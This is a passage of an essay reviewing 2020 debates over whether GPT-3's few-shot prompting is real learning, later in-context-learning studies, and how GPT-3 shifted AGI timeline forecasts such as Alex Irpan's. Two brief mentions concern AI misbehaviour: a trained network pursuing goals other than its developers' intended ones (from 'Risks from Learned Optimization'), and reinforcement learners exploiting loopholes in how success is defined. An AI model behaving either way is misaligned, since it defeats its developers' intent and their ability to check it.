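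The number 50 is a little misleading, because the researchers supplied that many examples whether or not the model needed them. GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 99.6% with one. On three-digit addition it scored 34.2% with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty. The first example produced most of that gain, but the other 49 added about 15 points, and they can't have done it by revealing that the task was addition. They may have helped the model to add. They may also have given it stronger evidence that this was the sort of text in which the sums are correct, since plenty of writing on the web contains wrong ones.

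Shah also connected the result to a worry from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper that AI safety researchers often discussed. It describes how a trained network might learn to search for ways of achieving a goal, which might differ from the one its developers intended. That requires networks to develop general-purpose procedures nobody designed, and Shah thought GPT-3 was some evidence that they can. He thought it supported the idea that networks learn to reason generally, but not the idea that they learn to search in pursuit of an objective of their own. This distinction seems right, because nothing in the GPT-3 paper tested whether the model had objectives.

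### What a forgotten carry shows

In the same thread, another commenter pointed to the paper's suggestion that forgotten carries were a sign of real calculation, and called this evidence against the common claim that current methods can't reason. A user called abergal replied that a model would make the same mistake if it had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column. Asked for 47 + 38, such a model would get 5 for the units and 7 for the tens, and answer 75 instead of 85.

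The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that the largest model got essentially all two-digit sums right, so it must usually have carried when needed. Someone else asked whether it ever carried when it shouldn't, which would have been useful to check.

The column-by-column method gives the right answer only if no column except the leftmost adds up to ten or more. Two random digits add up to nine or less in 55 of 100 cases, so the method would get 55% of two-digit sums right and about 30% of three-digit ones. The largest GPT-3 model scored 100% and 80%, which rules out the simplest version of abergal's explanation for that model. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half the two-digit sums right, close to the method's 55%, but less than a tenth of the three-digit ones, so it wasn't adding reliably by column either.

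GPT-3 therefore had some way of handling carries, even if it was a collection of partial tricks. The mistakes are still poor evidence for reasoning, because a clumsy calculation and a partly memorised one would both produce them.

One user in the thread had predicted in March 2019 that GPT-3 would appear in 2020, with 100 billion to a trillion parameters and about 400 gigabytes of training text. These predictions were all roughly right, but the user was less accurate about what the model would do. They had expected it to produce pictures from text and text from pictures, at 70% of human performance, and GPT-3 did neither. Gwern replied that this prediction had depended too much on how OpenAI would divide its projects, and that it would have been wiser to predict outcomes that several kinds of system could reach.

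### A disappointing paper

The blogger nostalgebraist, who knew GPT-2 better than most of the people praising GPT-3, raised the fullest objections. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text, and his Tumblr bot, which ran on the largest version, had made more than 5,000 posts. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, published in late May 2020, he argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown people that making a transformer much larger brought surprising abilities, but in his view everyone knew this by 2020. Other groups had already trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters.

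nostalgebraist complained that GPT-3 didn't even do well on benchmarks. Researchers had created SuperGLUE because transformers had made an earlier suite, GLUE, too easy. GPT-3 only narrowly beat the far smaller BERT-Large on SuperGLUE. He conceded in the comments that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because GPT-3 saw fewer examples (though many of SuperGLUE's training sets are also small) and GPT-3's users don't have to store a separate model for each task.

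He had also expected a paper about few-shot learning to show what happens as examples accumulate. The paper had dozens of graphs of performance against model size, but on first reading he found only one of performance against the number of examples. In that graph, which covered SuperGLUE, performance rose from no examples to one and was then nearly flat. He had missed another graph near the start of the paper, which he found more impressive, but it didn't change his mind.

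Gwern replied that half the paper's graphs compared zero, one and several examples. He had a point, because comparing one example with many does show whether the later ones help. On Natural Questions, the first example raised GPT-3's score by about 8 points and the rest added about 7 more, so the SuperGLUE curve was not typical of every test. But three settings per task reveal little about where the gains stop, which matters for understanding what the examples contribute.

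### Knowing how, and knowing what to do now

The more lasting part of the critique concerns what GPT-3 could be learning from the examples. nostalgebraist granted that GPT-3 hadn't memorised a table of answers, and considered two other explanations for its arithmetic. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, or it might have a general capacity for abstract tasks that would let it pick up an invented arithmetic, in which the plus sign means something else, as easily as the real one.

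If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic in training, 50 solved examples should hardly matter, because the model could already interpret a plus sign. If it instead had a general capacity to work out formal systems, the examples would matter a great deal, because they would identify one system among a huge number of possible ones. Such a capacity would be a kind of general intelligence unrelated to language, and he saw few reasons to expect it in a language model. He also doubted that OpenAI believed GPT-3 had it, since the company would surely have made it the headline.

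His best guess was that OpenAI's researchers thought of each task as having two parts, knowing how to do it and knowing that one is supposed to do it now. On this view, the model learns the skill in training, and the prompt indicates which skill to use. He thought arithmetic was a terrible way to test this. He wondered what a fiftieth sum could add to the first 49, apart from ruling out trick systems that match addition 98% of the time.

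The dilemma is a little too simple because it treats a skill as either present or absent. GPT-3's skills were often unreliable, and examples could make an unreliable skill work more often without teaching it from scratch. The scores on three-digit addition seem to fit this pattern. Still, the argument shows why the phrase "few-shot learner" can mislead. A person who reads 50 sums and then adds correctly has not necessarily learned addition from them, and the same is true of a model.

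He was most impressed by GPT-3's use of made-up words, such as "farduddle". Linguists use similar tests to study how children learn language, and earlier language models had struggled with them. He was puzzled that OpenAI had treated this test as minor and used its graphs for about 40 other tasks, most of which interested him less.

One commenter under the post preferred the explanation that GPT-3 had some general reasoning ability, because it accounted for the arithmetic, the analogies and the invented words together. The commenter thought people assume that general reasoning must be extremely hard to develop because AGI would need it and AGI seems far away. An ability's usefulness doesn't show how hard it is to develop, so this is a fair argument against dismissing the idea in advance. But the analogies and invented words are weak evidence for general reasoning, since both are language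 tasks and nostalgebraist's doubt was about abstract tasks unrelated to English.

### The quarrel over the graphs

nostalgebraist spent much of the comment section arguing with Gwern and a user called dxu about whether few-shot performance would keep improving in larger models. He sorted the individual tasks by the shape of their curves. On several, including a test of word meanings called WiC and most of the reading-comprehension tests, he thought the curve was mostly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well short of fine-tuned models. On others, such as BoolQ and CB, the points bounced around too much to show anything. He found the trend more encouraging on translation, Winogrande and a few more.

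dxu read the same graphs as a series of sudden jumps. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had stayed level between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then leapt. CB, a small test of whether a speaker is committed to a claim, also leapt at the largest size. dxu listed eight cases like these, including arithmetic, and argued that a flat curve might therefore be about to turn upwards. If tasks that had defeated smaller models kept giving way, the unevenness between tasks was a reason to expect more from scaling.

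At first nostalgebraist thought this point about jumps was fair and important, but after looking at the graphs again he concluded that most of the jumps were indistinguishable from noise. He was probably right about CB. The usual version of that test has fewer than 60 questions, so a single answer moves the score by nearly two points. BoolQ has more than 3,000 questions, so a jump there is harder to attribute to a small sample, although the choice of examples in the prompt could also have contributed.

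A later comment under nostalgebraist's post reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap to fine-tuned models on WiC just by writing better prompts. The model had not changed, so the original curve had reflected the prompt as much as the model. This undermines nostalgebraist's forecast that the flat curves would stay flat, at least for WiC, but it fits his broader view that few-shot scores are a poor way to find out what a language model knows.

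The irritable tone of nostalgebraist's post makes that broader view easy to miss. He compared himself to a dog owner who reads a badly designed study of whether dogs feel empathy and then has to defend himself against the charge that he doubts his own dog. He thought that GPT-2 already understood a good deal about language and that fine-tuning was an effective way to access that understanding. He asked whether few-shot learning looked promising as a component of AGI and answered "no", because he saw no clear trend toward human performance on most tasks. He added that transformers might still play a role if there were a better way than prompting to draw out their abilities.

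dxu's other complaint was that he had no right to be unsurprised. What would he have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters? He answered that he would have expected better text prediction, similar gains on benchmarks and a persistent lead for fine-tuned models. All of these came true, but he wrote them down after seeing the results, and they contain no numbers. dxu took the answer as proof that he had never had a real model of what scaling would do. It is the same test that Gwern set for AI researchers, and the critic failed it about as badly as the enthusiasts did.

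Gwern was much ruder, accusing nostalgebraist of pretending not to know what the paper meant for AI risk and for OpenAI's plans. nostalgebraist said he had sincerely wanted to know, and the conversation stopped there, without a stated bet between the two best-informed participants.

In June 2020, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote about the disagreement between Gwern and nostalgebraist on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He described both as smart people whom he broadly trusted on AI and who had done impressive work with GPT-2. Gwern had got it to write poetry, compose music and even play some chess. Both had spent months working closely with the model, so lack of experience can't explain why they disagreed. Alexander said he didn't know enough to decide between them and warned that his post would be somewhat incoherent as a result.

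### What the examples were telling the model

The best early evidence came from people who varied the prompt. nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) describes experiments in which a researcher who writes as janus tried to reproduce GPT-3's translation scores. A hundred pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from, so GPT-3's ability to translate it must have come from training. That leaves open why examples in the prompt improved its translations.

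When janus used a prompt without examples, the model often output a blank line or repeated the French sentence instead of translating it. BLEU, the standard translation measure, scores such answers near zero, and averaging over many sentences mixes these failures with good translations. A low average can therefore come from a model capable of good translation that often fails to identify the task. The results seemed to confirm this, since adding more examples brought no further improvement once janus made the request clear enough. A single example could even hurt performance, because the model sometimes treated its content as relevant to the next sentence.

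These experiments also affect how to interpret the graph with the widening gap. Larger models gained more from examples, but janus found that they also achieved a larger fraction of their best performance with only an instruction. They were better at inferring the task with or without examples. A larger model's higher few-shot score may therefore come partly from inferring the task better, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

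In a reply to nostalgebraist, janus described a task on which changing the style of the prompt helped GPT-3 more than adding ten examples. The task was to sort a list of five whole numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description and no examples, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but with the request written to look like documentation for the programming language Python.

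Even so, they drew different conclusions. janus thought GPT-3 had clearly learned how to sort such lists but sometimes failed to use that ability. nostalgebraist suspected that it had no sorting procedure and was relying on something like an average over many half-remembered programming tutorials, helped by a sense of which small numbers are larger than others. As evidence, he cited its unreliable sorting, in contrast to its nearly perfect grammar. Longer lists of unusual items would have been a better test. janus also still thought that GPT-3 could learn from a prompt in a broad sense, since it picked up a character's personality from a story and continued it.

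Around this time nostalgebraist reviewed his original post for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. He stood by most of it, especially the claim that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. He still thought that using 175 billion parameters to match BERT was an underwhelming result and, if anything, an accidental argument against prompting.

He also took back his description of the GPT-3 paper as about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. This was wrong even as hyperbole, he said, because it is valuable to know what happens after such a large increase in size, even if nothing novel happens. He still believed that large transformers are basically like small ones, but said he had wrongly presented this as a consensus. He also admitted that he had misjudged OpenAI's intentions. He had taken the results as a demonstration because he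 thought it obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, so the public interface to GPT-3 in June 2020 "blindsided" him.

His last and most revealing mistake was to assume that a few days spent preparing a dataset would always beat a clever prompt. That was sensible for a specialist with one fixed task, but most people don't have a dataset or the skill to use one, and they could type a request. Whether the model was learning or recognising made little difference to them, as long as it did what they wanted.

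### Tests with the wrong answers

Separating learning from recognition requires a task whose answer can't be found in the training text. In the comments on his post, nostalgebraist suggested testing GPT-3 on invented arithmetics. If GPT-3 could learn formal systems from examples, it should do nearly as well on a made-up operation as on addition, and its accuracy should depend on how complicated the operation is, not on how closely it resembles real arithmetic. Someone proposed a version in which the model has to infer the secret rule behind an @ sign from solved cases. Another commenter warned that many people would fail such a test too, so a failure wouldn't prove that the model lacked general reasoning.

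Later researchers tested a simpler version of the idea by changing the answers in the prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions and usually gave the model 16 examples. In one condition, they replaced each example's correct answer with one drawn at random from the possible answers. A model that had to learn the rule from those examples would have done no better than guessing, but accuracy typically dropped by only zero to five percentage points across 12 set-ups, which included GPT-3. The examples still helped because they showed the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of a reply.

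This is close to what nostalgebraist had proposed two years earlier. For familiar tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, the examples mostly show the model which task to do. But the experiment can't show that a model is unable to learn a new rule, because random answers don't follow one. A sensible reader who found no pattern in the examples would also fall back on what they already knew.

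In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels in their prompts, so that every favourable review was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Small models largely ignored the reversal and kept giving the ordinary answers, while large models followed the examples. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, fell from about 90% to 22.5%. The tests had two possible answers, so it gave the reversed one more than three-quarters of the time.

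The same researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed which word went with which kind of text. Large models handled this better than small ones. In this sense the models did learn something from the prompt, and the ability increased with size, as Shah had inferred from much weaker evidence. But they did not have to learn much, because they could already tell good reviews from bad ones and only had to attach a new name to each.

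Shah had also wanted to know what was happening inside the network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found part of the answer in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which studied small components of transformers that they called induction heads. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head looks up what came after it last time and makes that token more probable now. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Farquhar" once, the model will tend to predict "Farquhar" after the next "Mrs". Induction heads also work on sequences of random tokens, so they can't depend on the model having memorised the passage.

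The Anthropic team examined 34 transformers and found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as a model suddenly gets better at using earlier text. One-layer models never form them and never show the sudden improvement. In small models, disabling the heads also weakened this ability, which is stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The team suggested that induction heads, including ones that match similar items instead of identical ones, may account for most in-context learning.

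They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. After the sudden improvement, this difference was about the same in models of very different sizes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the graph in which larger models gain more from examples, because the two measure different things. A large model also gets more out of the first 50 tokens, which leaves less for it to gain from the rest. So how quickly in-context learning seems to grow with scale depends a good deal on how one defines it.

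Shah's hypothesis was about the diversity of training, and Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers to predict a number from several others. Each problem had its own hidden set of weights, and the prompt gave solved examples. When the training problems used only a limited number of sets of weights, the network treated every new problem as one from its training. Above a certain level of variety, it began to solve problems whose weights weren't in the training data. So the same kind of network can recognise tasks or learn them, depending on how varied its training was. But these were toy networks trained on numbers, and nobody knows where the corresponding threshold lies for ordinary language.

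In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning. In large-scale tests that tried to account for memorisation and prompt wording, he found it effective but limited on unfamiliar tasks. Models picked up regularities in the prompt, but their accuracy could differ widely between formally similar tasks, which would not happen with a general reasoner of the kind nostalgebraist thought "wild".

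### Which view the timeline argument needs

In his 2021 essay, nostalgebraist broke the enthusiasts' argument that scaling would lead to AGI into four claims. The first is that developers can keep lowering a model's loss by spending more on compute and data, and the second is that this might continue until only the randomness inherent in text remains. The third is that a model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities. The fourth is that each affordable reduction in loss makes models smarter by enough to matter. He accepted all but the fourth, which determines how soon AGI would arrive. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes 10 times the compute, AGI may be near, but if it takes 10^100 times the compute, the other three claims have no bearing on this century.

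The dispute matters for timelines because the enthusiasts' evidence about the speed of AI progress was mainly that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, and few-shot learning was the most impressive way in which it seemed smarter. If GPT-3 had gained a general ability to learn from a prompt, then a hundredfold increase in size had produced something new and very valuable, and another hundredfold increase might do so again. If it had mainly become better at guessing which familiar task the user had in mind, the increase had achieved much less.

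nostalgebraist thought that scaling mostly made existing abilities more dependable. A model trained to predict all kinds of text reduces its worst errors first, so it becomes passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything, and sudden leaps should be rare. He later added that he had written this without knowing about BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Preliminary results from May 2021 showed two tasks improving smoothly and two improving suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

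There is also a way to get sudden gains in ability without any new kind of learning. Suppose, janus wrote in reply to the essay, that a task takes 100 tokens and a serious mistake in any of them ruins it. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it almost never finishes the task:

$$0.90^{100} \approx 0.00003, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will complete a task requiring about 100 correct tokens in a row more than a third of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed about nine times in ten. A model could therefore go from useless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes just by becoming more reliable. nostalgebraist hadn't considered this before and thought it might explain the jump in arithmetic. It weakens his own case, because on long tasks a less noisy model can also be a much more capable one.

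A forecast of AGI from scale alone requires models to really learn from context, or to do something else that does the same job, because an AI that matches people across most intellectual work has to cope with tasks that nobody has written about. A forecast that AI will soon take over a lot of routine office work requires much less. Most of that work resembles something in the training text, so a model that reliably recognises tasks could do it. nostalgebraist expected larger language models to automate the routine linguistic tasks that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and to be "highly impactful, but banal".

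Two readers who gave numbers under nostalgebraist's original post relied on different parts of the evidence. One was already fairly confident that language models would keep improving with size, and raised their probability of this from 60% to 90%. They also raised their probability of being within five years of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from about 20% to 30%. This reader was responding to a confirmed prediction about scaling, so whether the prompts had taught GPT-3 anything made little difference to these estimates.

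The other reader raised their probability that scaling current techniques would lead to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%. They cited the sudden jumps that dxu had listed and GPT-3's apparent ability to reason about non-linguistic problems from examples in a prompt. That forecast did depend on few-shot prompting being learning. Nobody had yet tested that interpretation, although a few made-up arithmetic problems could have begun to test it.

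## Two forecasts with a before and an after: a comment on GPT-3's fiction and Alex Irpan's blog post

After OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020, some readers changed their forecasts because of what it wrote. One went from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. In August, Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who worked on robots, moved his median date by five years. Both gave their old figure alongside the new one, which few others in the debate did.

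### Harry Potter in the style of Ernest Hemingway

Gwern, one of the outsiders with early access to GPT-3, published a long page of its creative writing, including poems, puns, dialogues and parodies (Gwern, 2020). He feared that the GPT-3 paper's benchmarks wouldn't impress anyone who didn't already know them.

The Harry Potter parodies began as a challenge from Scott Alexander, who asked for a program that could rewrite Harry Potter in the voice of Ernest Hemingway. Software could already redo a photograph in the style of a painting, but with text it could do little more than turn a favourable product review into an unfavourable one.

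When Gwern first asked GPT-3 to summarize the first Harry Potter book in Hemingway's style, it copied the summary in the prompt and added a joke that Hemingway would have given up by the third word. Other prompts also failed, producing obscene one-line reviews of famous novels or lists of invented chapter titles. Gwern then wrote the first few sentences of a Hemingway version. GPT-3 finished the paragraph ("Death didn't leave him less dead than he had been a second before") and went on to parody other authors, more than twenty in one run. In its P. G. Wodehouse parody, the headmaster turns his lorgnette "precisely three-quarters of a millimeter to port" while reproaching Harry for looking too tidy.

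Many of the others are poor. The George Orwell parody is just the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and one of the Edgar Allan Poe parodies starts by reciting "The Raven". A Herman Melville passage from a later run is about a hipster and his beer and doesn't include Harry Potter. Gwern printed these along with the good ones and reported other failures. He couldn't get a new version of "Jabberwocky" under any settings, because the model kept reciting the original. He also tested it on parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or an odd number of ones. GPT-3 rated the two answers about equally likely, however many solved examples he added.

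### What readers took from the samples

In a LessWrong thread about the samples, one reader said their intuitions had just shifted towards shorter timelines. The reply began "Same" and gave the figures of 40 and 10 years, but didn't define human-level AGI or explain how the writer arrived at either number.

The fiction probably wasn't the only reason for the new forecast. A participant in the same exchange, probably the person who made the forecast, was also impressed that another early user, Andrew Mayne, had got GPT-3 to summarise an encyclopedia article on quantum computing for either a second grader or an eighth grader. They thought people would look back on GPT-3 as the "Wright brothers" moment for AGI. They noted that it was much better than the 13-billion-parameter model and that a large company could easily pay for a model a hundred times bigger. They found it reassuring that the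 scaling laws were due to break down at about GPT-3's size, but they weren't relying on that happening.

The Harry Potter parodies shifted someone else's view the most. Earlier GPT models had seemed to them like a very advanced Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words usually follow the last few. But GPT-3 had inferred that it was supposed to write parodies in different styles, which seemed to them to require some kind of reasoning. They weren't sure reasoning was needed, but said that if recognition and mimicry were enough, then mimicry could achieve more than they had thought, and reasoning might matter slightly less.

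This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on settling what the model was doing internally. But the observation is weaker than it sounds. In the successful prompt, Gwern described parodies of Harry Potter "in the style of various famous authors" and then supplied the start of one. That left little ambiguity about the task, and GPT-3 had produced the wrong kind of output for several vaguer requests. Its ability to combine Harry Potter with the styles of authors who had never written about him was impressive, and Gwern had not seen GPT-2 do anything similar.

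Another reader had already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at perhaps 20%. GPT-3 alarmed them at first, but they decided the alarm was mostly unwarranted because the model was roughly what they would have expected. If they now wanted a shorter timeline, they reasoned, they must have made a mistake when they first evaluated GPT-2 the year before.

On this account the forecast may still change, but the next model should change it less. Somebody who can already predict that GPT-4 will alarm them should be alarmed now. The same reasoning could apply to the reader whose forecast moved to 10 years, since OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, its scores and several samples of its writing weeks earlier.

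It is possible to estimate how strong the new evidence would have to be to justify that reader's move. Suppose they had thought AGI equally likely to arrive in each year, provided it had not arrived already. A median 40 years away then implies this chance of AGI within the next 10:

$$1 - 2^{-10/40} \approx 0.16$$

Going from 16% to 50% multiplies the odds by a little over five. To justify that, the evidence the reader had seen would have to be about five times as likely if AGI is less than 10 years away as if it is further off. The parodies alone don't seem strong enough, because a good literary mimic could easily have existed in 2020 even if AGI were 40 years away. The argument that companies could afford much larger models might justify some of the rest of the increase, but only if those models would also be much more capable.

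### One sample in five

A reader who was especially struck by an essay GPT-3 had extended asked to see the raw output, to find out how many completions it took to get a good one. Gwern pointed to existing collections of unselected text, but said it wasn't practical to generate a hundred long completions for each of his own prompts, because the web interface was tedious and kept failing.

Gwern estimated that with GPT-2 he had read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3, he needed about five samples, or perhaps three, once he had found a good prompt. That is an improvement of 10 to 20 times or more, and it is the most useful number on the page for a forecaster. But it is one person's impression, and he knew which model had written each text. It also leaves out the failed prompts, which were most of the work for the Hemingway parody.

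How much the selection matters depends on the claim. Gwern argued that samples can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. But a good sample proves something only if it didn't take too long to find, since, by his own comparison, a program typing random letters would eventually produce a page of Shakespeare. One good parody in five is far too many for luck, so the samples show that GPT-3 could imitate authors, though not that it could be trusted to do so unsupervised.

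The difference grows with length. For some of the longer pieces, Gwern cut a completion off where it went wrong and had the model continue from there. Suppose a piece takes four such steps and one continuation in five is good enough at each. A person who chooses as they go will read about 20 continuations. With nobody choosing, all four steps will go well only once in 625 attempts:

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{625}$$

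The blog post *AI Fan Fiction or: Barry by Terry Pratchett* (2020) describes a similar experience with a hard-boiled detective story about Harry Potter. It reports plenty of non sequiturs in GPT-3's output but considers them easy to filter out, and concludes that GPT-3 could already write better fiction than most people. Easy filtering makes the model more useful as a tool, but knowing which paragraph to throw away is part of writing, and a person was still doing that here. A forecast of AI that does most human work has to include this selection too.

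### Irpan's two forecasts

Irpan's revision was more careful and much smaller. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) defined AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at "almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". He preferred to define AGI by its effect on society rather than by how it works.

Readers on LessWrong found the definition hard to apply. One pointed out that most people 200 years ago worked in farming, and machines now do more than 95% of that work. If people keep moving to whatever machines can't yet do, it's unclear which jobs the 95% refers to. Irpan later added that AI doing 95% of everybody's work would count, as well as AI doing all the work of 95% of people, but this doesn't settle whether the jobs are those of 2020 or of the year in question.

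The table gives his dates and the remaining wait in years. The fifth column shows what the wait would have been in 2020 if he had kept his old date.

| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | Wait in 2015 | Wait in 2020, old date | Wait in 2020, new date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

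Irpan's median date for AGI moved five years earlier, while the fiction reader's moved 30, from about 2060 to about 2030. In 2015 Irpan expected to wait 35 years, and in 2020 he expected to wait 25, but half of that drop came from time passing, not from a change in his forecast. The fair comparison is between each person's wait as of 2020 under the old date and under the new one. Irpan's fell from 30 years to 25, or by a sixth, while the fiction reader's fell from 40 to 10, or by three-quarters.

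Both measures use only the median, which leaves out much of the change in Irpan's forecast. In 2015 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, and in 2020 he raised that to 50%. If the fiction reader again thought AGI equally likely in each remaining year, their probability of AGI by 2045 would have risen from about 35% to 82%. That is a rise of 47 percentage points against Irpan's 40, so by this measure the two revisions are almost the same size.

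The main reason is the odd shape of the 2015 forecast, which put 40% of the probability between 2045 and 2050 and another 40% in the 20 years after that. Irpan called this split "absurdly skewed" and corrected it. He also said he had been surprised too often since 2015 and should have been less certain, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. Some of his revision therefore corrected the old forecast and was not based on any particular advance in AI.

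LessWrong readers thought Irpan hadn't corrected his forecast enough. The new forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 15 years and a 40% chance of arriving in the next 10. That works out at about 0.7% a year until 2035 and then nearly 6% a year, assuming AGI hasn't already arrived. One reader said this implied a fairly strong view of how the next 20 years would go, and thought the chance for the first 15 years should be substantially higher. Another found the problem much more obvious after plotting the forecast. This exchange led to the thread in which LessWrong users posted their own distributions.

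Irpan wrote that the particular years, and the choice to move by 10 years instead of 5 or 15, came from "a gut feeling". He wanted readers to look at why his thinking had changed and make their own adjustment.

### Better tools and fewer labels

Irpan's first specific reason came from an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no moment when everyone could see it was near. Irpan had heard the main point from friends, so he didn't read the essay for years. When he did, another of its arguments changed his mind. Yudkowsky argued that researchers conclude AGI must be far off because they struggle to get anything working with their present tools, but that their tools will improve.

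In computer vision, for example, people once designed the features that a program looked for in an image by hand, until neural networks that learn their own features made that work obsolete. Irpan cared about controlling robots, and vision was a tool for that, so other people's progress on vision helped his own field. He also pointed out that small improvements multiply. Ten improvements of 26% each make a system about ten times better ($1.26^{10} \approx 10$), with no single breakthrough. He thought his neglect of tools justified "shaving off a few years" from his forecast.

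This is a good argument against a particular mistake, and it explains why his old forecast was too late. But it doesn't depend on GPT-3, so it would have been just as good in 2015.

The second reason was about data. In 2015 most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled, and Irpan had expected the labels to become a bottleneck. Labelling ten times as many examples takes a lot more work, whereas a model ten times as large can be trained without ten times as many people. The reinforcement learning he worked on had a similar problem, since somebody has to define success and check that the system isn't exploiting a loophole in the definition.

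To see how bad the bottleneck might be, Irpan compared two scaling laws. One, from 2017, implied that an image classifier ten times as large needs about 56 times as much data ($10^{1/0.573}$). The language-model law from Kaplan and colleagues implied only about 5.5 times as much ($10^{0.74}$). He attributed the difference to training time, because the 2017 models trained until they stopped improving, while Kaplan and colleagues assumed a fixed amount of compute. He settled on a range of 4 to 50 times as much data, and even the low end would require many labels.

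Systems that learn from raw data, as GPT-3 did, avoid most of this. Irpan was also impressed by several recent methods, all from the previous few months, that learned about images without labels. He still thought learning from raw data was "100% not" good enough yet, but it was closer than he had expected. A bottleneck he had counted on to slow progress now looked easier to get around. This is a better reason to move a date than general amazement, because a specific assumption in the old forecast had turned out wrong.

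### GPT-3 and the share of compute

GPT-3 prompted Irpan's post but not the whole revision of his timeline. He wrote that he had already updated it "before people started toying with GPT-3", so the public demonstrations can't have been the original cause, though the paper could have been. The five-year change in his forecast is best treated as a response to five years of developments in machine learning, of which GPT-3 was an unknown share. He said that GPT-3 alone was no reason to radically change his beliefs about what was possible.

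Irpan was most interested in the code. In July a developer, Sharif Shameem, had shown GPT-3 turning a plain description of a web page layout into working code. Irpan thought that if this ability became five times better, it might greatly speed up routine programming and also help with research. Automated searches for better AI designs can explore only the options that somebody has programmed, and a model that writes code might make adding new ones much quicker.

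Irpan's argument didn't depend on few-shot prompting being a form of learning. He listed among GPT-3's problems that it couldn't learn anything it hadn't already learned from predicting text, which is close to nostalgebraist's view. He also said that the model had no intentions and that finding out what it knew took some skill at writing prompts. He compared this to using the search engines of his childhood, when people learned to avoid short words and put the important ones first because the results were worth it. So he could largely agree with nostalgebraist about what GPT-3 was doing but still disagree about how much it mattered.

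Irpan's last reason was the role of computing power. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from more compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020 his guess was 65% compute and 35% algorithms. He suspected that many humanlike ways of learning would emerge in larger models, and that people overestimate how special human intelligence is. He argued that more reliance on compute means earlier dates, because the supply of ideas depends on the number of researchers, while worldwide demand for computers drives hardware improvements.

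The change from 50% to 65% is less exact than it sounds. Irpan called the split a "horrid simplification", since better hardware lets researchers test more ideas and better ideas make more of the hardware. Turning the split into a date also requires an estimate of how much compute AGI needs, and he disliked the usual method of comparing computers with the brain. A LessWrong reader asked why someone who credited compute with 65% of progress gave only a 10% chance of AGI by 2035. The reader expected that by then a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times as much compute and companies would spend 1,000 times as many dollars, for a total of 20,000 to 100,000 times more compute. The question is fair, but the reader's figures don't show whether that would be enough for AGI either.

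Irpan tested his view by assuming that AGI was near and asking how it could have happened. In his story, someone builds a very useful app on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and the revenue pays for hardware to train larger models that also handle images and sound. Researchers everywhere converge on the few methods that improve with scale. He thought this unlikely because so many things had to go right, but still worth taking seriously. His greatest doubt was whether learning from raw data would work as well outside language.

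Irpan thanked Ajeya Cotra, among others, for comments on drafts of his post. Her long report on AI timelines followed a month later, so their forecasts are not quite independent.

### Irpan's later forecasts

In January, Irpan (2024) moved his 10% date from 2035 to 2028 and added a 25% chance by 2035. He kept his 50% date at 2045 and his 90% date at 2070. He now attributed about 80% of progress to compute.

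Looking back at the unlikely story from 2020, he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". ChatGPT was the app, and it had attracted billions of dollars for hardware and a crowd of competitors. He thought he had been right that something important was happening at scale, but wrong about how many new ideas people would need to make use of it. In 2020 he had expected it to be very hard to give a text predictor anything like intent. Further training on examples of people's instructions and good responses turned out to be enough to make a model act as if it had intent. A model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size did better with this training than GPT-3 did without it.

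Surprisingly, Irpan's median didn't move. Between 2020 and 2024, his probability of AGI before 2035 rose from 10% to 25%, his probability for the following decade fell from 40% to 25%, and his probability for after 2045 stayed at 50%. He explained that AGI would take a while if scaling stopped working and wouldn't take long if it continued, so he brought the early dates forward and left the late ones alone. But he also thought the evidence made the scaling hypothesis more likely, which should have lowered his probability of the slow outcomes.

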